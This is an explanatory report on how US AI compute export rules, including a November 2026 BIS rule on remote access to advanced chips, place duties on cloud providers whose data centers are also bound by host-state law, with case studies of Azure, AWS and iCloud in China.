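# Cloud providers caught between host-state law and home-state AI compute rules

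## Why AI compute rules rely on cloud providers

A cloud provider runs data centers and rents out their computers over the internet. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are the largest American providers; Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent are the largest Chinese ones. AI developers often rent computing power ("compute") from these companies instead of buying it. Since 2023 the US government in particular has tried to control who uses powerful AI chips by placing duties on the companies that rent them out. A provider may have to identify a customer, report it to the government, refuse to serve it, or cut it off.

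A compute rule is a legal rule on who may use large amounts of AI computing power, and on what conditions. Provider-based enforcement requires cloud providers to identify, monitor, report or refuse customers in order to enforce a compute rule. This is simplest when the provider, the data center and the customer are all in one country. But the big providers build data centers around the world, where they must also obey local law. That law may forbid them to hand over customer records, or penalise them for dropping a customer.

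### Training and running a model on rented chips

Training a large AI model requires AI accelerators, chips built to do huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. A big training run uses tens of thousands of them, generally in one place because they constantly exchange intermediate results. Few firms can pay up front for that many chips plus the building, power supply and cooling.

So the firm rents computing power from a cloud provider. It opens an account, provides payment details and chooses the type of chip, the number of machines, their location and the rental period. The provider assigns it a cluster, which is a group of linked computers. The firm uploads its own code and training data, starts the job and, at the end, stores the finished model, a very large file of numbers. To offer the model to the public, the firm rents chips again, loads the file onto them and accepts users'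 requests over the network. The provider bills the firm for the hours it uses.

In this arrangement, called infrastructure as a service, the customer gets the machines and supplies nearly everything that runs on them. With platform as a service, the provider also manages the software for building or training a model. With software as a service, the customer uses a finished program, such as a chatbot. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, pointed out in a brief on a US bill, *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, that a rule limited to infrastructure services would miss a customer who trained the same model on a managed platform.

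### What a provider can see

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) interviewed six commercial cloud providers for *Governing Through the Cloud* and read the privacy policies of several more to find out what these companies know about their customers. They sorted the information into five kinds.

| Information | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, card data, IP addresses | Yes | Much of it |
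| Billing records | Type of chip, hours of use | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Measurements inside each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | At some providers | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| The work itself | Code, training data, model settings | Typically not, by design | Already hidden |

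A cloud provider can tell from its billing records whether a customer could have crossed a legal compute threshold. A customer that rents *N* chips, each capable of *r* operations a second, for *t* seconds can carry out at most *N* × *r* × *t* operations. For example, 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, could carry out at most about 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. The true figure will be lower, since no cluster runs at full speed all the time.

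The invoice does not show whether the customer trained one large model, trained twenty small ones or answered users' questions. To find out, a provider has to look at patterns in the measurements. A long training run keeps the chips steadily busy, produces regular traffic between machines and exchanges little data with the outside internet. Heim and colleagues cite a classifier that distinguished among AI jobs of ten different designs with 95% accuracy, using data from more than 3,000 jobs. They doubt that the result would hold in a commercial cloud. In most such studies the researchers ran the jobs themselves, on few kinds of hardware. A 5% error rate could also be too high when each false alarm means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

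Identifying the customer is the harder problem for a rule aimed at companies from a particular country, because the rule depends on customer details, the easiest item on the list to fake. A buyer can also rent through a subsidiary or front company whose papers are genuine. Banks deal with this through "enhanced due diligence", in which they trace the beneficial owner, the person or firm that ultimately controls the customer. Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers do the same for the few customers who rent at very large scale.

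### Four roles for providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* makes the general case for enforcing AI compute rules through cloud providers. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the paper, had proposed know-your-customer checks for large compute customers in 2023, borrowing the idea from finance. The paper expanded this idea into four roles for providers.

As a securer, the provider protects models and data from theft. Providers do this reasonably well against opportunistic attackers but, in the paper's assessment, not well enough against state-backed hackers. As a record keeper, the provider records who used which machines and for how long, so that investigators can trace an incident. Providers already keep most of these records for billing.

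Verifying takes more active work. The provider checks that customers are who they claim to be and that they run what they declared. For example, if a law requires developers to notify the government of very large training runs, the provider can ask for proof of notification before giving access to the cluster. Finally, as an enforcer, the provider limits or ends a customer's access. Closing an account is easy and routine, but in 2024 providers could not block one model while leaving the account open unless they looked at the customer's code or data.

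Reporting to the government is separate from all four. A provider can keep records for years and release them only in response to a warrant, or it can be required to report certain customers without being asked. This difference matters abroad, where local law may let a provider keep a file but forbid sending it to a foreign government.

Governments already use private companies to enforce rules. Airlines check passengers' identities and deny boarding, and banks keep records and stop suspicious payments. Cloud providers suit this role because only a few can host the largest AI workloads, and each serves many AI firms. They also allow finer control than a ban on chip sales, because a provider can slow, suspend or restore a rental as it learns more about the customer, while a seller loses control of a chip once it is sold.

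A customer can get around the scheme by splitting its work among several providers so that none of them sees all of it, much as money launderers break up a large payment into small ones. Developers can also move to a country with laxer rules, which is why Heim and colleagues thought the scheme would need many governments to join. They acknowledged that they had not worked out how it would operate across jurisdictions, especially the legal side.

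IAPS later examined whether US export controls cover rented compute. Since 2009, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs those controls, has issued advisory opinions that treat cloud services as outside them, so a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy an advanced chip could often rent one. IAPS estimated that such rentals could amount to the equivalent of 670,000 Nvidia H100 chips, enough to raise China's total access to advanced AI compute by about 60%. The Remote Access Security Act, the bill that the IAPS brief discusses, would give BIS clear authority over these rentals. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) adopted three of the roles (record keeper, verifier and enforcer) and asked which governments could claim authority over a data center through the company that operates it.

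### Home state and host state

The home state is the state whose compute rule the provider is expected to carry out, usually the one where it has its headquarters. The host state is where the provider runs data centers or does business, so that state's law also binds it. For an American provider with a data center in Indonesia, the United States is the home state and Indonesia is the host state.

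A state can claim authority over a provider on three grounds: where the machines are located, who owns the data center, and who supplied the chips. These correspond to the three levels of "compute sovereignty" in *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025).

Location is the most familiar basis for jurisdiction. International law lets a state regulate what happens on its territory, and a data center is a building with an address, a power connection and local staff.

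A state can regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. Richardson and colleagues call an operator's nationality a "jurisdictional hook" because it gives the home government some legal authority over a facility outside its borders. The United States and China already use this hook to obtain data. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2025) notes that the US CLOUD Act of 2018 can give American authorities access to data that US companies hold anywhere in the world, and that scholars think China's National Intelligence Law has comparable effects.

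Technology is the most disputed basis for jurisdiction. US export law places conditions on American-designed chips that still apply after the chips leave the country, even if a foreign company owns them and runs them abroad. These conditions could apply very widely, because Richardson and colleagues found US-designed chips in every AI project whose chips they could identify.

Suppose a Seattle company owns a rack of chips in Jakarta and rents it to an Indonesian AI firm with a Chinese parent. The US government orders the company to cut the customer off. It has a sound claim to jurisdiction because the provider is American, and it may have a second if the chips are American too. The Indonesian government orders the company to keep serving the customer, which has broken no Indonesian law. Its claim is also sound because the rack is in Indonesia. The company cannot obey both orders, even though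 each government is acting within its authority.

International law does not settle which of the two claims the company must follow. Richardson and colleagues stress that a government can claim jurisdiction without having control. Whether it can obtain the data or stop the service depends on its power to enforce, the company's cooperation and any agreements between the states.

### How much AI compute foreign firms run

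The Jakarta rack is more than a curiosity because most countries do not run their own AI data centers. Hawkins and colleagues surveyed nine leading cloud providers, which hold about 70% of the world market, and counted their cloud regions, or clusters of large connected data centers. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they found 225 regions, of which 132 had AI accelerators, across 33 countries. The United States hosted 26 of the 132, China 22 and the European Union 27.

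American companies ran 87 of the 132 AI regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies 6, according to The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI*, which reported on the same research. Even if American firms ran every AI region on US soil, 61 of their 87 would still be outside the United States. By the same reasoning, at least 17 of the 39 Chinese-run regions are outside China. The operator's home state therefore differs from the host state in at least 78 regions, or 59% of the total. Within the EU, non-European firms run at least 21 of the 27 regions.

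These figures count places rather than chips. The OECD acknowledges in *The geography of AI compute* that the method records which types of chip a region offers but not how many, so a small installation counts as much as an enormous one. The method also leaves out clusters that companies build for their own use.

Richardson and colleagues tried to account for size by using investment as a stand-in for computing power. They collected public information on 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, worth about $360 billion. US companies operated only 18% of the projects but 48% of the value, and 56% of the value among projects with a reported AI purpose. Operators from the host country accounted for 11% of the value.

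From this they estimated that the US government could claim some authority over about 76% of the world's compute. That adds the 54% of capacity that an industry estimate places inside the United States to 48% of the remaining 46%, or 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48). The true share could be higher or lower. The researchers could not identify an operator for 36% of the value, and some of that probably has American operators, which would raise the share. Chinese projects are badly under-reported, which would lower it. The data stop in the third quarter of 2024. The estimate also depends on who counts as the operator. The list of Chinese operators includes 21Vianet, which runs Microsoft's Azure service in China using Microsoft's technology.

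The 76% figure measures where Washington has a legal argument, but host governments have legal arguments too. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins mapped the data centers of the six largest American and Chinese providers in October 2023 and found that countries with a history of military disputes with one of the two powers were less likely to host its cloud. Taiwan imports far more from China than from the United States, yet its large cloud facilities were all American. Lehdonvirta and colleagues conclude that host governments choose whose infrastructure they admit, because they control their own territory and can block foreign investment. That legal power does not depend on the statistical evidence, which is thin. The sample has only 37 countries and territories, and the effect loses significance in a model that gives each of them its own baseline.

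A provider with data centers in dozens of countries has some leverage too, because it does not depend on any single location. A threat to its operating licence therefore puts less pressure on it than on a local firm. How much less depends on what the market is worth to the company and whether the company holds the licence.

The United States and China are the hardest test of when a host state's claim overrides a home state's rule. US compute rules largely target Chinese users, and inside China, customers of Microsoft's cloud deal with a Chinese company.

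## Listing what US rules require of the provider

For most of the history of cloud computing, US export controls did not apply to renting out computing power. In November 2026, BIS extended licensing requirements to a large part of the rental business. A provider's obligations under US rules now depend on who its customers are, who owns them and how much computing power they rent.

### How renting came under control

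Under BIS's Export Administration Regulations, a company exports when it ships a server abroad, sends code abroad or lets someone abroad download its software. Renting out a server does not fit this definition well, because the server stays where it is while the customer sends instructions and receives results. In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud was not subject to the regulations, and it reaffirmed this position in 2014. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the Washington law firm Wiley, BIS took a similar view of foreigners remotely using software on American servers, as long as they could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

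The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025, was much broader. It would have sorted countries into tiers, required licences for advanced chips worldwide and placed new controls on certain model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took 18 months. In the meantime, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips went to data centers that served Chinese AI companies.

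In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened its policy on selling chips to China but added conditions about remote users. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials consider applications for certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of presuming refusal. The company that receives the chips must run rigorous know-your-customer checks to prevent unauthorised parties from using them remotely. The applicant must also list remote users who are located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company is based in one of these places. A Chinese cloud company that buys the chips must therefore screen its customers under US rules, and the licence application must name its Chinese customers.

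The chip controls also require a licence to send advanced chips to any firm whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the firm itself is. BIS issued guidance on these foreign subsidiaries on 31 May 2026. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could not lawfully receive the chips without a licence, but it could still rent them from a Malaysian data center with no Chinese owner. The November 2026 rule deals with that arrangement.

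### When a provider needs a licence

BIS released the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it already binds companies while BIS collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it and directed its release. Reuters noted that it followed press reports that the Commerce Department had failed to curb chip smuggling and Chinese use of overseas data centers. The stated purpose, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), is to keep companies from getting around the chip restrictions through data centers in third countries. ("Super intelligence" here just means AI. A presidential order changed the official term.)

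The official text is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). Its main provision, 15 CFR § 744.24, covers exports, re-exports and in-country transfers of advanced AI chips and servers containing them. A company needs a licence for any of these if it knows a data center will use the chips to give a company from a listed country access to a significant volume of computing power.

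The listed places are Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, known as Country Group D:5. These include China and, for export control purposes, Hong Kong. The rule covers a customer if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a listed place. A firm with its office, staff and servers in Jakarta is therefore covered if its ultimate parent is in Shenzhen. BIS reviews licence applications case by case, so a provider may be able to get a licence to keep such a customer.

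An export sends an item out of the United States, and a re-export sends it from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in who uses an item, or what they use it for, within a single foreign country, even if the item doesn't move. Because the rule covers in-country transfers, it applies to rentals of chips that are already abroad.

Suppose a Malaysian data center bought 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2025 to serve local customers, and in 2027 it wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese-owned firm. It must get a licence before the rental starts because the chips now have a restricted use, even though they never leave Malaysia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that this requirement applies even if whoever holds the chips had no part in the original sale.

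BIS thus regulates rentals through the chips, and has not declared every rental to be an export. Wiley's lawyers conclude that the rule materially narrows the old position on cloud services without entirely overturning it. The rule still seems not to cover a Chinese company that rents from a data center in Virginia. A chip that never leaves the country is not exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, and BIS describes the new control as one on overseas data centers.

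"Knowledge" in the export regulations includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty, and BIS can infer it from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts. A provider that rents 5,000 chips to a newly founded Singapore company without asking who owns it cannot safely claim it didn't know. The rule also requires data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories to perform "robust due diligence" on customers, including their direct and indirect owners. A provider that checks carefully but is deceived by convincing documents has a much better defence, although it has still given a restricted customer the computing power.

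The rule covers "direct or indirect" access, so a provider that contracts with a reseller also has to find out who rents from the reseller.

### The threshold in chips

A significant volume means more than 12,000,000 TPP. TPP, or total processing performance, is the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,832 (1,979 × 8). A customer therefore crosses the threshold at 758 H100s (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96).

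| Nvidia chip | Approximate TPP per chip | Chips needed to pass 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 (2022) | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 (2024) | 36,000 | 334 |

Because the threshold is fixed, fewer chips are needed to reach it with each new generation. The number is already small compared with the tens of thousands of chips in a big training run, so a provider has to watch many mid-sized customers as well as the few largest.

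TPP measures speed, however, so the threshold concerns how much computing power a customer can use at once, not how long the customer can use it. In a year, 757 H100s running at full speed could perform about 2.4 × 10^25 16-bit operations, nearly a third of what 10,000 of them could do in 90 days. A developer willing to take longer could still train a substantial model without passing the threshold.

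Splitting the chips between buildings does not necessarily keep a provider under the threshold. The total covers a single data center or several "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a provider gives a Chinese customer 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 in Singapore, each site supplies about 6.3 million TPP, which is under the threshold. If the sites are linked, their combined 12.7 million TPP is over it. The big cloud providers routinely connect their sites, so much of a provider's network could count as one installation.

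The same customer could still rent 400 chips from each of two unconnected providers, the kind of splitting that Heim and colleagues warned about.

The rule is less clear on whether BIS counts each customer separately or adds up all customers from listed countries. If a data center rents 300 H100s to each of three unrelated Chinese companies, each company has about 4.7 million TPP and the three together have about 14.2 million. The data center needs a licence only if BIS adds the three together.

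BIS's official explanation of section 744.24 supports the first reading where it refers to computing power for "an entity" headquartered in a listed country. Elsewhere it refers to data centers that supply significant volumes of compute to "companies" from those countries, which fits the second. Wiley's lawyers use the singular in their summary, while Morrison Foerster's use the plural. The word "aggregate" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to all of one customer's chips or to the chips of all covered customers.

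Morrison Foerster's lawyers say companies should raise the threshold and the method of adding up in their comments to BIS. They also suggest that operators with several sites consider separating the machines that serve covered customers from the rest. Until BIS clarifies the point, the cautious course is to add up all covered customers across all linked sites. That costs money, because the provider would turn away or seek licences for customers the rule may not apply to.

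### Services that were already running

Many data centers were already renting chips to Chinese companies on 19 November. BIS gave those above the threshold 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", which threatens their supply of new chips. BIS does not say outright that the existing service becomes illegal after that date, but a provider that depends on new chips has good reason to treat it as a deadline for cutting customers off.

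Providers may also have to worry about past conduct, because BIS makes several claims in the rule about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Morrison Foerster calls these claims significant but contestable. A provider that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions could point out that BIS itself had told the industry that cloud capacity was outside the regulations.

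The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that online retailers and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show. BIS considers them a smaller threat to national security. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that the customer must use the computing power only for this purpose and that the exception comes with reporting requirements.

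Exclusive use is hard for a provider to check. A Chinese retailer could run its recommender on 2,000 H100s during the day and train a language model on them at night. The bill would not show the change, and measurements of the cluster might not either, because many recommender systems also need training. The provider could limit the software on the machines, demand the right to inspect them or ask the customer for a signed declaration, which would be the cheapest option but also the easiest to falsify.

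### The five added countries

The November 2026 rule's second licence requirement depends on where the chips go, regardless of who rents them. Anyone sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now needs a licence, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that buyers there will divert the chips. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the National Security Advisor.

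This part of the rule requires no licence for chips going to American companies or their subsidiaries if the exporter reports the shipments. This exclusion does not apply to the rule on large Chinese customers. For example, a Seattle company can send 2,000 H100s to its own data center in Jakarta without a licence, but it needs one to rent 1,000 of them to an Indonesian firm with a Chinese parent.

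An Indonesian cloud company that wants the same chips needs a licence to receive them, even if all its customers are Indonesian. The requirement gives American providers an advantage in the five countries. It also helps Washington enforce its rules through providers, because Washington can directly regulate the operator of each data center that an American company builds in place of a local one.

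### Providers that are not American

The licence requirement applies to a Malaysian or Emirati provider that uses covered chips, even though it has no American headquarters. BIS places the duty on the owner or operator of the overseas data center, or on any other party making the transfer, regardless of nationality.

The US rules apply because of the chips. The foreign direct product rule extends US export rules to many goods that foreign factories make with American technology or equipment, including Nvidia chips made in Taiwan. The regulations often exempt a foreign product if American parts make up only a small share of its value, but the new control has no such exemption. According to Morrison Foerster, it "sees through" the foreign product to the covered chip inside, so a company cannot avoid the control by building American chips into its own server.

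Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, BIS can impose a civil fine of twice the value of the transaction on an American provider, and a wilful violation can lead to prison. Collecting a fine from a company with no property or staff in the United States is much harder, so BIS relies on restricting the company's future supplies. It can put the company on the Entity List, which means suppliers need a licence to send it American goods or technology, and officials often refuse to grant one. It can also issue a temporary export prohibition.

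These measures should matter most to a provider that plans to keep growing with American chips, since it will need new hardware, spare parts and software updates. A company that already has all the chips it wants, or that can switch to Chinese ones, has less to lose. A provider's contracts with its Chinese customers may also be worth more to it than its next order from Nvidia.

The Commerce Department also plans to watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" of the rule and to consider import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower export control status against them. Host governments therefore have a reason to help enforce the US rule, even where the provider has broken no local law. China's Commerce Ministry responded to the rule by warning of countermeasures.

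### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control remote access itself. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it has not become law. It would let BIS require a licence for a Chinese company's remote use of a chip in the United States, which the November 2026 rule does not seem to cover. The bill would also make such controls easier to defend in court, because a company that challenged the current rule could cite the opinions in which BIS had placed cloud computing outside its own regulations.

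The dispute over the bill's definition of cloud services is about which kinds of software that authority should cover. A definition limited to infrastructure services would not cover the managed platforms that IAPS warned about. But a definition that includes finished software could cover an ordinary chatbot subscription, since the chatbot runs on chips in a data center. A provider would then have to check who owns a vast number of small customers that could never train a large model.

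A threshold would exclude most of those small customers, but it would not resolve the harder case of a Chinese company that buys a very large volume of answers from an American model and uses them in its own products. The company controls no chips and trains nothing, but thousands of chips may be running to serve it. The November 2026 rule also leaves some doubt about this case, because it covers computing power supplied "to or for" a company, directly or indirectly, and BIS cites running advanced models as a concern alongside training them.

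### Early effects on contracts

The first figures come from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks the chip industry. By early December, the firm had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or providers had delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared, according to a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

The figure combines delayed and cancelled contracts. A provider waiting for a licence, or for BIS to explain how to count TPP, may delay a contract and sign it in March, whereas a cancelled contract is lost to that provider. The count also covers less than three weeks, and neither cloud companies nor their customers have published a matching set of contracts. The figure still suggests that companies acted well before the February deadline.

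SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese labs may move training to China and use overseas data centers mainly to run finished models. It estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have already reached China, so the labs would not have to rely on Chinese chips alone. The overseas providers on which the rule depends would then no longer host the training.

### What the provider has to do

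Together, the rules create the following work for a provider that serves Chinese customers. Some of the duties formally fall on the chip exporter or the licence applicant, but the provider holds the information that those parties need.

- Identify each customer, its direct and indirect owners and the headquarters of its ultimate parent. Where the customer is a reseller, identify the companies that rent through it.
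- Keep records of those checks, of the chips each customer can use and of the sites that supply them. The export regulations generally require companies to keep records of covered transactions for five years.
- Report to BIS whatever a licence application or an exception requires. This can include a list of remote users, shipments under the exclusion for American companies and the use of chips for recommender systems.
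- Refuse a new rental that would take a covered customer over 12,000,000 TPP, unless BIS has granted a licence or an exception applies.
- Cut off or reduce an existing service if the provider has no licence by 17 February 2027. The same problem arises later if a customer outgrows the threshold or a Chinese company buys it.

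## Finding out who controls the cloud in the host country

A provider can carry out these duties only if it knows who its customers are and can control the machines they rent. In China, a foreign brand on a cloud service doesn't show that the foreign company can do either. An Azure customer in Shanghai uses software that Microsoft wrote but has its contract with a Chinese company, which also runs the data center. If BIS told Microsoft to close that customer's account, Microsoft would have to ask the Chinese company to do it.

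A local operator is a host-state company that holds the licence and runs a cloud service built on a foreign firm's technology. Seven questions establish how the two companies divide control.

| Question | Why the answer matters for a compute rule |
|---|---|
| Who holds the licence to sell cloud services? | The host state can close this company's business. |
| Who owns the data center and the machines? | The owner decides who enters the building and what hardware goes in. |
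| Who signs the contract with the customer? | This company has the legal right to refuse or drop the customer. |
| Who holds the customer's identity and billing records? | Only this company can identify the customer and report it. |
| Who has administrator access? | Administrators can see which machines are busy and limit what a customer rents. |
| Who supplies updates and repairs? | The supplier can let the service decay, but usually for everyone at once. |
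| Who can switch the service off? | Cutting off one customer takes different powers from shutting down the whole cloud. |

The legal right and the technical ability to act may belong to different companies. A foreign firm may have a contractual right to object to a customer but no way to disconnect it. Or one of the firm's engineers may be able to disconnect the customer through a remote login but have no right to use it that way.

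### Why China requires a local operator

China regulates cloud computing as a telecommunications business, so a company that sells infrastructure or platform services needs a telecom permit. According to Microsoft's *Azure Go China Playbook*, a guide for customers, only locally registered companies with less than 50% foreign investment can apply for one. Yang reports in *Microsoft, 21Vianet Extend China Cloud Partnership* that a 2017 policy on cloud services requires Chinese companies to operate them and foreign firms to find a qualified domestic partner. When Microsoft and 21Vianet renewed their partnership in 2018, Microsoft announced that 21Vianet had obtained the newly required cloud licence in August 2017.

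In April 2024 China's industry ministry loosened the ownership cap by beginning a pilot that lets foreign investors own all of a data center business in parts of Beijing, Shanghai, Hainan and Shenzhen. Azure in China still uses the older arrangement.

The licence gives the Chinese government strong leverage over 21Vianet, which could lose its whole cloud business if it defied a regulator. An American order addressed to Microsoft does not threaten 21Vianet in this way.

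### Who runs Azure in China

Shanghai Blue Cloud Technology, a wholly owned subsidiary of Beijing 21Vianet Broadband Data Center, has sold Azure in China since 2014 using technology licensed from Microsoft. Microsoft calls the subsidiary 21Vianet, as does the subsidiary itself, and Microsoft's guide describes the data centers as 21Vianet's.

A business customer must have a legal entity in mainland China. It signs an agreement with 21Vianet, usually for three years, and pays in yuan. It can also buy through a reseller, which sets its own prices. Even then, the customer must sign an agreement with 21Vianet, so the operator knows the customer's name.

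21Vianet probably has good records of its customers' names. Chinese law requires online service providers to verify users' real names, and a business has to show its state-registered business licence, as Microsoft explains in its compliance notes. But US rules depend on where a customer's ultimate parent has its headquarters. 21Vianet's *General Inquiries* lists Coca-Cola among the companies using the service. Coca-Cola's Chinese subsidiary would have a Chinese business licence and an American parent, so 21Vianet would need to trace ownership beyond the licence to apply the US rule.

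Azure in China is also physically separate from Azure elsewhere. It has its own website for managing machines, its own sign-in system and its own network addresses, which Microsoft lists alongside the global ones. A company that uses both clouds must maintain two user directories, although an administrator of one can invite users from the other as guests. Microsoft cannot disconnect a customer in Shanghai by suspending the same customer's account in Singapore.

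21Vianet handles suspensions in China. Without involving Microsoft, it disables accounts for nonpayment, restarts disabled enterprise accounts by hand, and may suspend a website whose owner fails to register it with the police within 30 days of launch.

It is less clear who has administrator access. Microsoft states in its guide, a document meant to attract customers, that it has no access to customer data that 21Vianet hosts in mainland China. "Customer data" in cloud contracts usually means customers' stored files and databases, so the statement does not settle whether Microsoft receives usage totals, for example to calculate its licence fee.

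According to the guide, customers with premium support also get a call from a senior engineer at "the technology licensor", which is Microsoft. An engineer who diagnoses a fault may need to see logs or settings. A regulator would want to know whether Microsoft's engineers can log in themselves, whether they need 21Vianet's approval for each session, and whether they could stop a customer's machines. If the engineers only advise 21Vianet's staff by telephone, their support gives Microsoft no control over the cloud.

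### Old chips and half the services

Azure in China has far weaker AI hardware than Azure elsewhere. Microsoft's June 2026 list of the machines it recommends there for training AI models includes only two Nvidia chips, the V100 and the T4. In its notice about the V100's retirement, Microsoft directs Chinese customers to the T4 and the A10, a chip it recommends for graphics and small AI jobs. In the version for customers elsewhere, it recommends the H100.

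The documentation isn't consistent. A Microsoft page on machine learning lists the V100 as the only AI chip in the Chinese regions. None of these pages lists an H100 or anything newer for Chinese customers.

The V100 dates from 2017 and can perform about 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second. That gives it a TPP of about 2,000 (125 × 16), roughly an eighth of an H100's, so matching the 758 H100s that cross the threshold in the November 2026 rule would take about 6,000 V100s. Memory is also a limit, because the largest V100 machine on Microsoft's list has four chips with 16 gigabytes each, or 64 in total. A model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and would not fit.

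US export controls explain much of this. After BIS tightened its chip rules in October 2023, Nvidia could still export only one of its existing AI chips to China, the V100, according to heise online's *Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips from Google and Microsoft*. The controls thus limited Azure in China by blocking exports of better chips, without requiring Microsoft or 21Vianet to check customers.

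Little had improved by mid-2026. In July 2025, 21Vianet's cloud stopped offering AI chips for containers, which let customers rent computing power without managing a whole machine, according to Microsoft's *部署使用 GPU 资源的容器实例*. The V100 machines in one northern region were due to retire in June 2026, but Microsoft's newer notice gives June 2027. Five months after BIS eased its H200 policy, Microsoft's list of training machines there included no H200s.

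Customers in China also get fewer services. *The Complete Guide to Microsoft Azure China*, by AppInChina, a firm that helps foreign software companies enter the market, counts 124 services there, compared with 241 worldwide. Microsoft's *Get started* page shows that the Chinese catalogue includes tools for analysing documents, screening harmful content and building machine-learning models. Some of these tools lack features, such as running machine-learning jobs on Kubernetes, software for managing large groups of machines.

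OpenAI's models are the most important omission. In July 2024 Microsoft told reporters that eligible Chinese customers could use them through Azure regions outside China. Microsoft runs those regions itself, so it has much more control over a Chinese customer using them than over the same customer using a region in Shanghai.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, already has a large contract with Azure. In November 2026 it was in advanced talks to spend about $500 million more, mostly on OpenAI's models, according to *ByteDance nears $500m Azure deal for OpenAI models, The Information reports* (2026). OpenAI blocks most Chinese companies, but Microsoft has the right to resell its models and does not apply the same restrictions.

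On global Azure, Microsoft signs ByteDance's contract, sends the bills and can close the account. If BIS decided that such a deal needed a licence, Microsoft could comply without asking anyone in China. The customer's nationality therefore doesn't determine whether enforcement through the provider can work. Such enforcement can reach a Chinese customer that rents abroad from Microsoft, but may not reach an American company's subsidiary that rents from 21Vianet.

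### Amazon has two local operators

Amazon Web Services has two regions in China, each run by a different local operator. Beijing Sinnet Technology runs the Beijing region, and Ningxia Western Cloud Data Technology runs the Ningxia region. Customers need a separate Chinese account and a contract with the operator of the region they use. Both operators would have to act to cut a customer off from Amazon's technology throughout China.

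Even people in the industry disagreed about what the law required of such partnerships. In May 2017 a Microsoft executive claimed that Azure was the only American public cloud operating legally in China. Darrow (2017), in *Microsoft Again Claims Most-Favored Cloud Status in China*, asked Lydia Leong, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, about the claim, and she called it "completely untrue". She said that Sinnet's role in Beijing met the same requirements as 21Vianet's. Amazon said that Sinnet billed and managed customers on its behalf.

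Six months later Amazon agreed to sell Sinnet some of the physical equipment behind the Beijing region for up to 2 billion yuan, then about $300 million, but kept the intellectual property. Reuters reported at the time that Amazon said it was selling because Chinese law barred foreign companies from owning or operating certain cloud technology.

Very little changed for customers, who used the same software under the same brand before and after the sale. But if the US had ordered a rack removed from the Beijing data center after the sale, it would have had to deal with a different owner. Ownership can change in a single transaction, so a regulator needs to ask the seven questions again whenever the partners change their contract or sell assets.

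### Apple gave its users' data a Chinese owner

Apple's iCloud is the best-documented case of a local operator changing which country's law applies to a customer's records. The service stores photos, messages and other personal files, but doesn't rent out AI chips.

In February 2018 Apple moved the iCloud accounts of its mainland Chinese users to Guizhou-Cloud Big Data (GCBD), a company owned by the Guizhou provincial government. Jack Nicas, Raymond Zhong and Daisuke Wakabayashi of the New York Times investigated the arrangement in *Censorship, Surveillance and Profits* (2021), using internal Apple documents and interviews with current and former employees. They reported that Apple had given GCBD legal ownership of these users' data. New terms of service named GCBD as the provider and Apple as an additional party, and allowed both to access the data.

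The US Stored Communications Act generally forbids an American provider to give the contents of a user's account directly to a foreign government. Chinese police would normally have had to send their request through the US government, which could refuse. After the transfer, they could ask GCBD instead. Someone who had helped set up the arrangement told the reporters that Apple believed it protected the company from American law.

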